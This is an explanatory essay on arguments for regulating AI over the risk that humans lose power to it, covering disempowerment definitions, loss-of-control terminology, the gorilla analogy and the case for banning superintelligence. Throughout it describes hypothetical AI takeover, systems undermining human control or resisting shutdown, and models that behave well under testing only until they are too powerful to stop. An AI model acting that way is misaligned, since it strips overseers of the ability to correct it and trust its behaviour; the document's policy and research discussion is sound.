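# Arguments for regulating AI on the ground that humans could lose power to it

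## What human disempowerment means and how it becomes a case for regulation

Human disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of the ability to decide its own future, whether or not people survive or live well. The term comes up mostly in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). Some scientists, campaigners and legislators fear that people could lose this ability to AI systems more capable than humans, and many of them want governments to regulate AI for this reason. Their proposals range from licensing, which would require developers to get official approval before training or releasing a system, to a ban on superintelligence, AI that exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Opponents reply that the danger is speculative, or that the rules would do more harm than good.

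The fear of losing power to machines is about as old as the computer. In a 1951 talk, published after his death, the mathematician Alan Turing considered what would happen if thinking machines were possible. He reasoned that they would not die, could improve one another's thinking, and would soon surpass human abilities. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he concluded, referring to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). Scholars still disagree about how serious he was. The physicist Anthony Aguirre takes the prospect seriously, and in *Close the Gates* (2024) he quotes the passage in arguing that humanity should choose not to build such machines.

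### Who loses power, and for how long

Extinction would permanently end human influence, but people can also lose their influence and stay alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes: the death of all humans, a collapse of civilization from which survivors can never rebuild, and permanent disempowerment. A large, healthy and prosperous population could be permanently disempowered, while a disaster that killed billions might leave the survivors able to eventually regain control of their own affairs.

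Under their definition, people are disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and every realistic means of getting it back. The second condition matters because people hand decisions to others all the time, and they have delegated power without losing it as long as they can still revise the arrangement or replace whoever (or whatever) decides for them. So anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why those remedies would stop working, and evidence that a society depends heavily on AI is not enough to show that they would.

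Misuse by people is another separate problem, because a human is still giving the orders. A criminal who uses an AI system to attack a power grid may do terrible damage even though the system works exactly as its user intends. If a small group uses AI to rule over everyone else, most people lose power to other people rather than to AI. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, deals only with AI takeover, in which AI systems themselves seize power from humans. He leaves out rule by a small group, as well as a slower route now usually called gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government until they lose their influence without any seizure of power.

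These distinctions matter to lawmakers because the remedies differ. Checks on who may buy access to a powerful model can hinder a criminal, and constitutional limits can hinder a would-be ruler, but neither does much about an AI system that nobody directs.

### Bales's three forms of disempowerment

Bales starts from two familiar meanings of power. Power over people is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. Power to do things is the capacity to act in a wide range of ways, including building a good life. He derives three forms of disempowerment from these meanings and from a concern with who steers society as a whole.

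**Domination** is illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who sets the training and picks the positions has power over the team, but it would be odd to call the players disempowered, because they consent and the coach acts for their good. AI systems would dominate people if they forced them to work for the systems' own ends, or policed them so that nobody could switch the systems off.

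**Incapacitation** is the loss of the power to build a decent life. AI systems might acquire so much land, energy and so many factories that people could no longer get food or shelter. This could happen even if the systems never gave anyone an order.

**Disenfranchisement** is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilization. In Bales's example, humans keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society on it, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilization in which humans have no say. Bales grants that some would not call this disempowerment. But disenfranchisement is the form closest to the general definition, because it can happen to people who are safe and comfortable. Whether it would be bad in that case is disputed. People who care whether humanity continues now make many decisions, and disenfranchisement would remove that safeguard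 against extinction.

Bales shows that more power for AI need not mean less for humans, because "power" can mean power over people or power to do things. When one side gains power over the other, the other loses power. But one side can become more able to do things without making the other less able. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, grows rich and influential, and the patients gain too. The standard reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, resources and technology help with almost any goal. This reason concerns power to do things, so it takes further assumptions to conclude that humans would be disempowered.

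One assumption is that some systems will have goals of very broad scope. A trading system that must make as much money as possible, for ever and by any means, has a motive to gather resources without limit, unlike one that must advise on a single trade within the next minute. Another is that AI passes through what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, where it is strong enough to overpower people but still has something to gain from their labour or to fear from their resistance. Far above that zone, it would have little reason to control anyone. It might still take what people need to live on, so incapacitation does not depend on the zone. A third assumption is that force would serve such systems better than trade. Bales finds the existing arguments for these claims speculative. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, but partly because he expects people to act against the risk, so his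 guess gives little reason for inaction.

### The several senses of "loss of control"

Legal texts use the term "loss of control" more often than "disempowerment". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers must assess, and California's Senate Bill 53 includes it among the critical safety incidents that they must report. Definitions vary, but the core meaning is that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down important AI systems.

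Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared a range of definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. A bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has among the broadest, which includes systems that deviate from rules set by their operators or act beyond their intended scope. Read literally, this might cover an airline's chatbot that grants discounts against company policy. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 uses a far stricter definition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts. It requires that one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". A regulator would find many incidents under the senators' wording but might find none under the report's.

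Stix and colleagues instead propose three degrees of loss of control. Deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. Strict loss of control, such as extinction, is permanent and maximally severe. They leave out human disempowerment because they consider it too uncertain, so the scale has no clear place for an outcome in which people are alive and well but powerless.

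Definitions also differ on how humans lose control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. A House of Lords Library briefing for a British parliamentary debate in January 2026 describes the passive case, in which decisions become too fast or opaque to oversee, people trust automated answers too much, or competition pushes organisations to automate more than they can supervise. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) studies only the active case, and only from the standpoint of the developer, which loses control when it can no longer reliably predict or steer the system.

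They build on a scale by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that shows why control is difficult even when nothing has gone wrong. At one end, a system follows orders literally. Next it applies common sense to them, then it works out what the user meant, and at the far end it acts without orders, on its own view of what people would approve of. Literal obedience is not always possible, because no system can fully obey the order "disobey me", and it is dangerous because people phrase orders badly. Each step away from it makes a careless order less harmful but leaves the human with less control.

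Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think that most of this literature asks about the wrong object. It asks whether people control the AI. They ask whether people control the things they care about, such as a reliable supply of food. Control, for them, is the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain and then reliably attain them. That takes four things:

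- the ability to set goals and to change them;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way;
- parts and subordinates whose own goals fit those of the whole.

AI can damage any of the four for one person, an organised group or humanity. A court overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence has lost some control over its work, even though no AI system has gained any. Conversely, people might keep what matters to them without directly controlling every AI system.

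This clears up a confusion, since writers often assume that losing control of AI means losing control of everything else and seldom explain how. But Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in this wider sense has been possible for a long time, and their cases include the *Titanic*, so the concept cannot by itself show that AI needs special rules. An argument for regulating AI on the ground of disempowerment has to concern a loss that affects humanity as a whole and that people could not undo.

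### The argument in five premises

In October 2025 the head of MI5, the British security service, warned of future AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Lord Fairfax of Cameron submitted a parliamentary question asking what the government was doing about it. The House of Lords Library noted that Britain had no legislation specific to AI at that time. A case for a law needs more than a warning of this kind.

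A well-known argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates in six steps, goes part of the way. Powerful AI agents will become feasible; there will be strong incentives to build them; well-aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones (systems that pursue aims other than those their developers or users intended) that still look attractive to deploy; some of the misaligned ones will seek power over humans; this will scale up to the disempowerment of all humanity; and that will be a catastrophe. Carlsmith's argument stops there. It has no step about what governments can usefully do, and it covers only AI that seeks power. A version broad enough for the whole debate about regulation runs as follows:

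1. AI will exceed humans in the abilities by which they keep control, such as planning, persuasion and the running of institutions.
2. Control then tends to pass from humans to AI, whether by takeover or by gradual disempowerment.
3. This would be very bad and hard to reverse.
4. The incentives of AI developers will not prevent it.
5. Regulation can lower the risk at an acceptable cost.

None of these claims has to be certain. Someone who gives the first four only modest odds can still favour a measure that imposes little burden, such as a duty to report incidents, because the possible loss is so large. Supporting a more burdensome measure requires more confidence in each claim.

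Premise 1 is already partly documented. By late 2026 advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time, works towards a goal, plans the steps, uses software tools and carries on with little supervision. In September 2024 Aguirre wrote that no system beat top experts at their own work, and cited tests in which models kept up with educated people on well-defined online tasks of up to about 30 minutes. Later models have exceeded both levels. Organisations have also handed real work to AI. Chin and colleagues report that Amazon made its own coding agent mandatory for most of its engineers, that an American general consulted ChatGPT on command decisions, and that the payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer service with AI, then had to start rehiring when quality fell. The Singapore Consensus adds agents with a high degree of autonomy in cyber operations,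 and systems that in certain scenarios use their limited ability to undermine human control. It counts this as evidence of separate component abilities, which does not show that present systems could cause a full loss of control.

People who want to prohibit superintelligence hold all five premises in a strong form. Aguirre expects people first to lose control *of* superhuman systems and then perhaps to lose control *to* them, so he sees no safe way to run such systems for now. He thinks regulation would sacrifice few benefits, because weaker AI can deliver nearly all the ones people want, and that hard limits on compute, the computing power used to train and run a model, make it feasible. ControlAI, a British campaign group, wants Parliament to ban superintelligence.

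Supporters of licensing and supervision share the worry about developers' incentives but read premise 2 as conditional: control will pass to AI if companies release systems that nobody has properly checked. They think an authority with the power to test systems and delay or refuse their release can prevent this. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asks for such powers, including compulsory testing before release, though it is concerned with a range of AI risks, not just disempowerment.

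A different group wants to protect human roles. It accepts premise 2 in its gradual form and relies much less on premise 1, since AI can displace people without being superintelligent, hostile, or even especially reliable. Premise 4 matters most here, and it applies to far more than AI developers. Every employer or ministry that automates a task may be acting sensibly, but their decisions may together produce an outcome nobody chose.

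Opponents need to reject only one premise, and they differ on which. Some deny premise 1, arguing that machines will never reach general intelligence. Yann LeCun, one of the most prominent AI researchers, has called the existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous". Advocates often support premise 2 by comparing humanity's prospects with the position of gorillas under humans, but Thorstad attacks the reasoning about power-seeking directly. He argues that an agent that would find power useful will not necessarily do anything to get it. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To disempower humanity, AI systems would have to want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently subjugate humanity to get it. Thorstad finds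 no good argument that they would. This is a serious objection to the takeover version of premise 2, but it has little force against the gradual version, which does not require AI systems to want anything.

Premise 3 also has critics. Chin and colleagues mention "AI successionists", who are open to digital successors taking humanity's place. One objection to premise 4 is that companies would not deploy systems that disregard human welfare, a possibility that Bales raises and leaves open. Many people who take the danger seriously still resist premise 5. In its 2023 policy paper on AI, the British government acknowledged risks but chose to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, to avoid "stifling innovation".

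## The comparison with gorillas, chimpanzees and other species

Gorillas are far stronger than people, yet people decide how much forest gorillas have to live in. Many of those who expect control to pass from humans to AI start from this fact. They argue that humans prevail over other apes because humans are more intelligent, so AI that was more intelligent still could come to prevail over humans. This species comparison is older than the computer, and people who use it have drawn very different lessons from it.

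### From Butler's machines to the "second species"

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the young Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". Butler applied the new theory of evolution to machinery. He compared the shrinking of clocks into watches to the way large animals had given way to smaller and better organised ones. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and Butler thought this power would do for machines what intellect had done for humans. He concluded that people were creating their own successors, and that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

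Butler thought machines would have good reason to treat people kindly, as people mostly treat their horses and dogs, because machines would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He even thought that people would probably be better off domesticated than wild. But he then called for the destruction of every machine, and argued that if anyone objected that this was impossible, it would only prove that people were already enslaved. Butler later included the piece in *Erewhon*, the novel that Turing mentioned in 1951, according to Osborne's entry on the letter in the *House Divided* archive.

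The letter is at least half a joke (Butler remarks that courtship between steam engines still looks remote). But Butler distinguishes losing power from being treated badly, which many later versions fail to do. He also saw that machines might stop needing people once they could reproduce by themselves. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks AI systems will soon reach a similar point, when they can develop their own successors without human help (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

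The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the comparison with gorillas in *Superintelligence* (2014). He attributes human dominance to a few capabilities that other animals' brains lack. He argues that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humanity would similarly depend on a machine superintelligence. He notes that humans have one advantage, because they make the first move.

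The book opens with a story about different animals. In *The unfinished fable of the sparrows*, a flock tired of building nests decides to raise an owl as a servant. One sparrow suggests learning to tame owls first. The elder replies that finding an owl egg will be hard enough, so taming can wait, and the flock flies off to look for one. The few birds that stay behind find it very hard to work out how to tame an owl without one to practise on. The fable may be more useful to a legislator than the gorilla comparison, because it concerns the order in which to do things. It also offers some support to both sides. The sceptical sparrow is right that the flock should not bring home an owl it cannot tame, but the flock may never get an owl if it insists on having a complete theory of taming first.

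The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the comparison its best-known name, the "gorilla problem", in *Human Compatible* (2019). He begins about ten million years ago, when the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. In this version the apes produce the more intelligent species themselves, as AI developers may. Edoardo Campanella of Harvard's Kennedy School, in a 2024 article for the Taipei Times, describes Russell's fear as a loss of both "supremacy and autonomy", and thinks autonomy matters more. A country such as Luxembourg can run most of its own affairs without having supremacy over anyone. Someone could therefore accept that AI will be the most intelligent thing on Earth and still deny that people must lose control of their own lives. Gorillas have lost both supremacy and autonomy, so their case doesn't show whether humans could lose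 one and keep the other.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, tried to turn the image into an argument. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, calls it the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of human mental work.) He found the idea plausible but vague, and replaced it with four claims. Without a concerted effort to prevent it, he argued, there is a significant chance that:

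- people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans;
- these AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals;
- their goals will be misaligned with human ones;
- the AIs will as a result gain control of humanity's future.

The comparison with gorillas by itself includes no claim about an AI's goals. Ngo's argument needs one because a highly intelligent system that had no goals, or only goals that people share, would have no reason to take control from anyone.

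Joe Carlsmith gives a short version of the argument in the first essay of his 2024 series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. The premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and the conclusion is "That's scary." He calls this "very far from airtight logic" but uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk.

Most of Carlsmith's essay is about what a story of conflict between species leaves out. He describes a filmmaker who dived every day to visit a wild octopus, which came to trust him and rode on his hand. Carlsmith would like people to meet AI with some of that gentleness. He also tells the story of Timothy Treadwell, an activist who spent thirteen summers among Alaskan grizzly bears, often said he would die for them, and refused to carry bear spray. In 2003 a bear killed and ate Treadwell and his girlfriend. Carlsmith thinks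 Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures but wrong to assume that they felt the same about him. People may make this mistake more easily with AI, since companies train it to seem human.

### Hinton's tigers, mothers and children

Hinton has used several of these comparisons. In an interview with CBS News in April 2025, he compared humanity to someone with a very cute tiger cub, who should worry unless they can be very sure that it will not want to kill them when it grows up. That August, Fortune (2025) reported that Hinton had compared AI and humans to mothers and babies, the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He proposed that developers give AI something like maternal instincts. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that by October 2026 Hinton was talking of "alien beings" and giving people only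 a couple of years to adapt to them.

Hinton gave the latest version of the comparison in November 2026, in a Toronto lecture covered by Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*. He compared human supervision of a much more intelligent system to asking a five-year-old to supervise "an extremely tough adult", except that the gap in intelligence could be far greater. He added that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. Parasites are an exception, since some fungi with no brain steer the ants they infect. But evolution gave the fungus its hold over the ant, and the baby its hold over the mother, over a vast number of generations. Developers would have to create such a hold by training, within a few years.

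These comparisons support different policies. The tiger cub comparison supports not building superintelligence unless people can be sure it is safe. The comparison with a mother supports building it but changing what it cares about. If the five-year-old is a fair comparison, a law requiring human oversight of superintelligence would achieve little, because the overseers would not understand what they were approving.

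Hinton's proposal for maternal AI may be a good way to avoid extinction, but it would not leave humans in control, as campaigners against disempowerment want. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but it does not decide where the family lives. One of Hinton's slides, quoted in BetaKit's report of a later talk, described AI that would want people to achieve "their full but rather limited potential". Hinton prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because, as TechCentral.ie quotes him, "you can't fire your mother". But a guardian that nobody can dismiss would leave humanity disempowered, even if it was devoted to human happiness, and humanity might never outgrow its dependence the way children do.

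### What gorillas, ants and horses each illustrate

Gorillas and chimpanzees illustrate the idea that greater capability brings greater power. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (existential risk) quotes a 2015 talk in which Bostrom asked why chimpanzees had never switched off humanity. People do have an off switch, he said, miming choking, but chimpanzees cannot use it because humans foresee threats and plan around them. He added that a superintelligent agent would do this much better than humans can. The comparison fits AI takeover, and it works only if AI systems have plans that people would want to stop.

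In an online question-and-answer session in 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking used ants to illustrate harm through indifference. He imagined a person in charge of a hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill anyway. AI could harm people in the same way, which Bales calls incapacitation. It could do so without seeking power over them if it pursued very large projects with too little concern for whoever was in the way.

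The comparison with horses concerns economic use and has little to do with intelligence, since tractors replaced horses without being smarter than them. The economist Wassily Leontief argued in the 1980s that machines might displace human labour as tractors had displaced farm horses. Gregory Clark, in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), counts 3.25 million working horses in Britain in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. He observes that all those horses could have kept their jobs at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have covered their feed. The example fits the argument about gradual disempowerment. Its main weakness is that people who lose their jobs to machines, unlike horses, still have ways to claim a share of what the machines produce, such as owning land, drawing pensions and voting.

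An objection to one comparison may therefore not apply to the others. If AI never develops any drive for power, the chimpanzee comparison loses most of its force, but the comparisons with ants and horses are as relevant as before. Likewise, statistics on jobs lost to AI are not evidence of whether a system would resist being switched off.

### The argument step by step

AI Impacts, a research group, breaks the gorilla version into premises. With its hidden assumption made explicit, the argument runs:

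1. When humans and other animals want different things, humans usually get their way.
2. The main reason is that humans have superior cognitive abilities.
3. Anything that surpassed humans in those abilities would usually get its way over humans.
4. AI will surpass humans in those abilities.
5. So humans will lose control of the future to AI.

AI Impacts' version of the argument also concludes that the future would lose most of its value if AI gained control. That depends on what AI would do with its control, which the comparison with animals does not show.

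Step 1 is broadly true. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) estimated in *The biomass distribution on Earth* that wild species make up only about 4% of the total mass of mammals, while humans make up about 36% and their livestock about 60%. Rats, mosquitoes and viruses are exceptions, flourishing despite long human campaigns against them because they are small and breed fast. Humans are large and breed slowly, so in this respect they are more like gorillas than rats.

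Gorilla populations have fared differently. Mountain gorillas number only a little over a thousand, but their population has grown for decades under close protection. Western lowland gorillas, which make up nearly all of the world's gorillas, are declining. *Guns, germs, and trees* (Strindberg et al., 2018) estimated that there were about 362,000 of them, falling by 2.7% a year, and named poaching, disease and habitat damage as the main threats. It also found higher densities of gorillas where people enforced wildlife laws.

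A less capable species can survive alongside a more capable one, and even recover, if enough members of the more capable species want it to. This is a fair reply to anyone who uses gorillas to predict human extinction, but a poor one to anyone who uses them to illustrate disempowerment, because gorillas have no say in whether people protect them. Marcelo Gleiser, writing for WUNC (2014), took Bostrom's point to be that gorillas depend on human goodwill, with some people hunting them and others trying to save them. People are largely responsible both for the recovery of some gorilla populations, which they chose to protect, and for the decline of others.

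### Does intelligence bring power?

Step 2 has attracted the most criticism. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them in any obvious sense. The term "cognitive abilities" is also very broad. It includes arithmetic, and people do not fear calculators for being better at arithmetic than any human.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that plants spread rapidly over the land in the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, and altered the atmosphere. Scientists believe that this helped to cause a mass extinction of three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than a plant. Richards and colleagues know of no species other than humans that has driven a less intelligent one to extinction. They also reject the picture of evolution as a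 contest for first place, arguing that species depend on one another and form no hierarchy.

An advocate can reply that intelligence need not bring power at every level. Ngo has in mind the particular abilities that let humans coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. An elephant has neither, so its failure to rule over moths doesn't count against his argument. This reply works, but it leaves only one species that has ever had the relevant abilities, and a single case is thin evidence for a general law. The calculator is also still a warning against inferring power from mathematical skill. Cocke (2026), in *How to Avoid the Fate of the Gorilla*, takes OpenAI's announcement that it had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, as a sign that humans may be on the way to becoming the gorillas. Mathematics at that level is far more than arithmetic,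 but it may not bring the ability to run institutions or win conflicts.

The Devonian plants show that a species can do enormous damage without being clever, which counts against the gorilla comparison. But they did that damage without hostility or awareness of their victims, which is the kind of harm people have in mind when they talk about ants and anthills. If the example is persuasive, it is a reason to worry less about being outwitted and more about side effects.

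### Culture and the step that may not repeat

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding (2020) accepts that humans are uniquely powerful, but he attributes this mainly to their ability to learn language, learn from one another and cooperate closely within groups. He disputes the usual explanation, which credits the individual brain, and points out that chimpanzees beat humans at some tests of working memory. In his account, these social abilities let people state and refine theories in symbolic language and improve on the tools of earlier generations.

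Vinding calls each change a step from zero to one, and argues that nobody can take such a step twice. Chimpanzees have no physics, while human physics already predicts the motion of the planets so accurately that a more intelligent being could improve it only somewhat. Vinding concludes that AI would not be as incomprehensible to people as people are to chimpanzees. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that goldfish fail to understand humans mainly because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas humans can work out a good deal about minds more capable than their own. The timing of humanity's rise also fits Vinding's argument, since early humans presumably had much the same potential as modern ones to learn science, but their power grew greatly only after thousands of years of accumulated culture.

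This history is sound, and it weakens the idea that a single brilliant machine would quickly surpass everyone. Vinding presents that idea as his main target, and says he does not mean to encourage complacency. But AI would not have to start from nothing, because it begins with what humans have already written down. AI systems can also copy themselves and share what they learn, which matters if human power comes from what passes between brains. Ngo expects copying and cultural learning among many AIs to be important in the move from human-level AI to superintelligence. Vinding may well be right that human power is collective, but then the relevant rival is a population of AIs with its own culture, and that is hardly more reassuring than a single brilliant machine.

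Nor does understanding guarantee control. A prisoner may know exactly how the prison works and still be unable to leave. Vinding's chess figures illustrate this. On the standard rating scale, a beginner scores about 300, the highest rating any human has reached is 2882, and estimates put perfect play at around 3600. Vinding uses these figures to argue against the popular picture in which all humans sit close together on a scale of intelligence, with AI far above them. The gap between a beginner and the best human is more than three times the gap between the best human and perfect play. But by his calculation, a player who is 700 points behind wins only about 1.5% of the time. Against a perfect player, the best human in history would understand every rule and much of the opponent's strategy, and would still lose almost every game. Chess is a narrow case, as Vinding acknowledges, and nobody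 knows how far above the best humans the ceiling lies in politics or war, but it shows that a relatively small gap in ability can decide who wins.

### Machines that need people

Step 3 applies a lesson from animals to machines, and Richards and colleagues think it fails because machines depend on people. Species usually wipe out others by competing for resources, hunting them or changing their environment. AI does not compete with humans for resources, since humans supply it with electricity, chips and raw materials. A superintelligence would presumably notice that it depends on humans and try to keep them alive, much as humans have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. People would become dispensable only if the whole economy were automated, from the mines to the data centres, and Richards and colleagues expect this to take a long time and offer many chances to intervene.

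Butler had made nearly the same argument in 1863, and he rightly concluded that being useful to a more powerful species helps a species survive but does little to keep it free. Cattle, pigs and sheep are among the animals most useful to humans, which is why livestock outweigh wild mammals by about fifteen to one, but their usefulness has given them no influence over how they live. Richards and colleagues were arguing against the fear of extinction, and mutual dependence is a reason to fear that less, but it offers no comparable protection against disempowerment. The chances to intervene are a better safeguard, as long as people notice them in time and are willing to use them.

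Step 3 has a different weakness. The gorilla comparison treats humans and AI as two teams, but humans have never acted as one team towards gorillas. Some people shoot gorillas, and others carry rifles to protect them. AI systems might also disagree, and some might side with humans. Hinton hopes for something like this, and BetaKit reports his view that only maternal AIs could protect people from rogue ones. This possibility makes the outcome harder to predict, but it does not put humans back in charge, because if some AIs defended people against others, the AIs would still decide the result.

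### Apes did not design humans

The comparison is weakest when applied to how AI is developed, which is the stage regulation would govern. Apes did not plan the human species, choose its instincts or test early versions of it, whereas AI developers choose the data, reward the behaviour they like and discard the models that disappoint them. Carlsmith concedes this when he compares AI to aliens on their way to Earth but adds that "we get to build the aliens". On this view, domestic animals would be a better comparison. People bred dogs from dangerous wolves, and a dog can live with a small child because generations of breeders preferred the tame ones.

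Ngo answers that developers do not yet know how to choose an AI's goals. In the conclusion to the same report, he argues that misalignment is the default because human wishes are complex and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. Hinton also distinguishes between a system that produces answers people like and one that pursues the goals they intended. Training rewards the first. Dog breeders faced a milder form of this difficulty, but they could tolerate mistakes because dogs could not hide their temper from them. A system more capable than its makers might behave well during tests for the wrong reasons.

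Because people design AI, they have an influence over the outcome that apes never had. How much influence depends on the state of the engineering, which cannot be learned from studying animals. The animal cases include stronger species that nobody designed, such as humans, and designed species that stayed weaker, such as dogs. As far as anyone knows, no species has ever designed one more capable than itself, so the comparison offers no precedent for the case at issue, in which people design an AI more capable than they are.

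The same difference gives people a reason to regulate. Unlike the ancestors of gorillas, who could not choose whether to produce humans, people can decide not to build an AI system, to build it more slowly, or to allow only kinds that they know how to control.

### What comes along with the image

Some critics object to any argument from animals, because each image brings assumptions that nobody has defended. A chimpanzee raised in a family home may attack its owners when it grows up, and a retriever almost certainly will not, so a speaker who picks the chimpanzee has already answered the question the comparison was supposed to help with. "Alien" suggests a mind with no human history behind it, yet today's AI is trained on human language and used in offices. TechCentral.ie makes a similar complaint about Hinton's comparison of AI to a mother, calling it sexist because it assumes that care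 is feminine.

Defenders of the comparison answer that nobody can observe superintelligence yet, so any description of it has to borrow from something familiar. People who expect AI to grow up as a friendly, well-integrated part of human society are also using an analogy, with children. Making the comparison openly at least lets listeners see what the speaker is assuming and look for differences. This is a reasonable defence of using analogies to generate hypotheses, but it does not make them evidence. Once a critic has pointed out that developers train AI, whereas nobody trained the first humans, repeating the gorilla comparison does not strengthen the case.

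The gorilla comparison does show that a species can lose control over its future to a more capable one, permanently as far as anyone can tell, without a war and without dying out. Humans have taken control from other species in this way many times. This is enough to answer the claims that humans will stay in charge simply because they always have been, and that a less capable party can always shut down a more capable one.

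The comparison with apes does not show that humans are likely to lose power to AI. Hinton estimates a 10% to 20% risk that AI will destroy humanity within decades. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that this figure was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Constantin reports that Hinton replied that he was only pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The bus analogy shows how to act if the risk is 10%, but Huang disputes the estimate itself. The comparison with apes cannot provide an estimate, because it offers only one example of a more intelligent species taking over, and that species, unlike AI, was not designed.

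The comparison with animals doesn't support any particular law either. Butler wanted every machine destroyed. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, wrote in a 2017 blog post that two species which both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, and concluded that the best hope was for humans to merge with AI. Hinton wants machines to have maternal instincts, and has also joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. Campanella calls for global governance, with the EU's AI Act as a first step. Cocke calls for slower development, with tariffs to get China to comply. He begins with Bostrom's gorillas, but he bases his case for a worldwide agreement on the treaty that protected the ozone layer, and his case for tariffs on game theory. Whether he is right depends on how governments behave, which the comparison with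 gorillas doesn't help to predict.

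## The case for prohibiting superintelligence

Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence make a mainly technical argument. They say that nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than its makers, and that people who lost control of one could never regain it. Because companies are trying to build such systems anyway, the campaigners argue that governments must forbid it. Most of them would lift the ban if somebody solved the problem of control.

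### Why they expect control to fail

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, make the most pessimistic case for prohibition. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) starts from how companies make AI. Engineers set up a training process that adjusts a huge set of numbers until the model's outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the model's aims are. Because training rewards good behaviour, the model may end up with any drives that happened to produce that behaviour during training.

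Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to illustrate how an AI's drives could depart unpredictably from its makers' intentions once it has far more options than it had in training. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, so people came to like sweet things. Once people had the technology, they made sweeteners with no energy in them, which nobody could have predicted by watching early humans forage. A superintelligence with unintended drives would have uses for the land and energy that people live on, and no particular reason to leave them any. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the superintelligence to win the resulting conflict and everyone to die.

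Engineers normally learn from their failures, but with superintelligence they might get no second attempt, because any system weak enough to test safely is unlike one strong enough to overpower humans. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to launching a space probe, which nobody can reach for repairs after launch. Their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) covers only present methods, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's draft treaty, keeps the book's restriction of the argument to developers who use "anything remotely like current techniques".

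Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, relies on a weaker assumption. In *Control Inversion* (2025) he breaks control into five abilities: to understand what a system is doing, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down. He asks which of these would survive a large gap in speed and complexity between the system and its human overseer. He compares the overseer to the chief executive of a company whose staff think and work far faster. At fifty times human speed, a system would do almost a year of work in its overseer's week. The executive would have to rely on summaries written by the staff and approve plans without being able to check them. Even loyal employees would start to work around an executive who slowed them down.

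Aguirre's argument is more directly about disempowerment than the argument from extinction is, because it still applies if the technical work goes well. A superintelligence that reliably did what it judged to be good for people would still be in charge, like Hinton's AI mother.

The case for a ban depends heavily on whether lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. Many developers expect to keep learning as each model helps to check the next, and they already find and correct a good deal of misbehaviour in current models. Supporters of a ban reply that a system may behave well only until it is powerful enough that humans can't stop it. Recent models sometimes detect that they are being tested, which makes good results harder to trust. This weakens the main evidence that humans could control stronger systems, though it doesn't prove that they will fail to.

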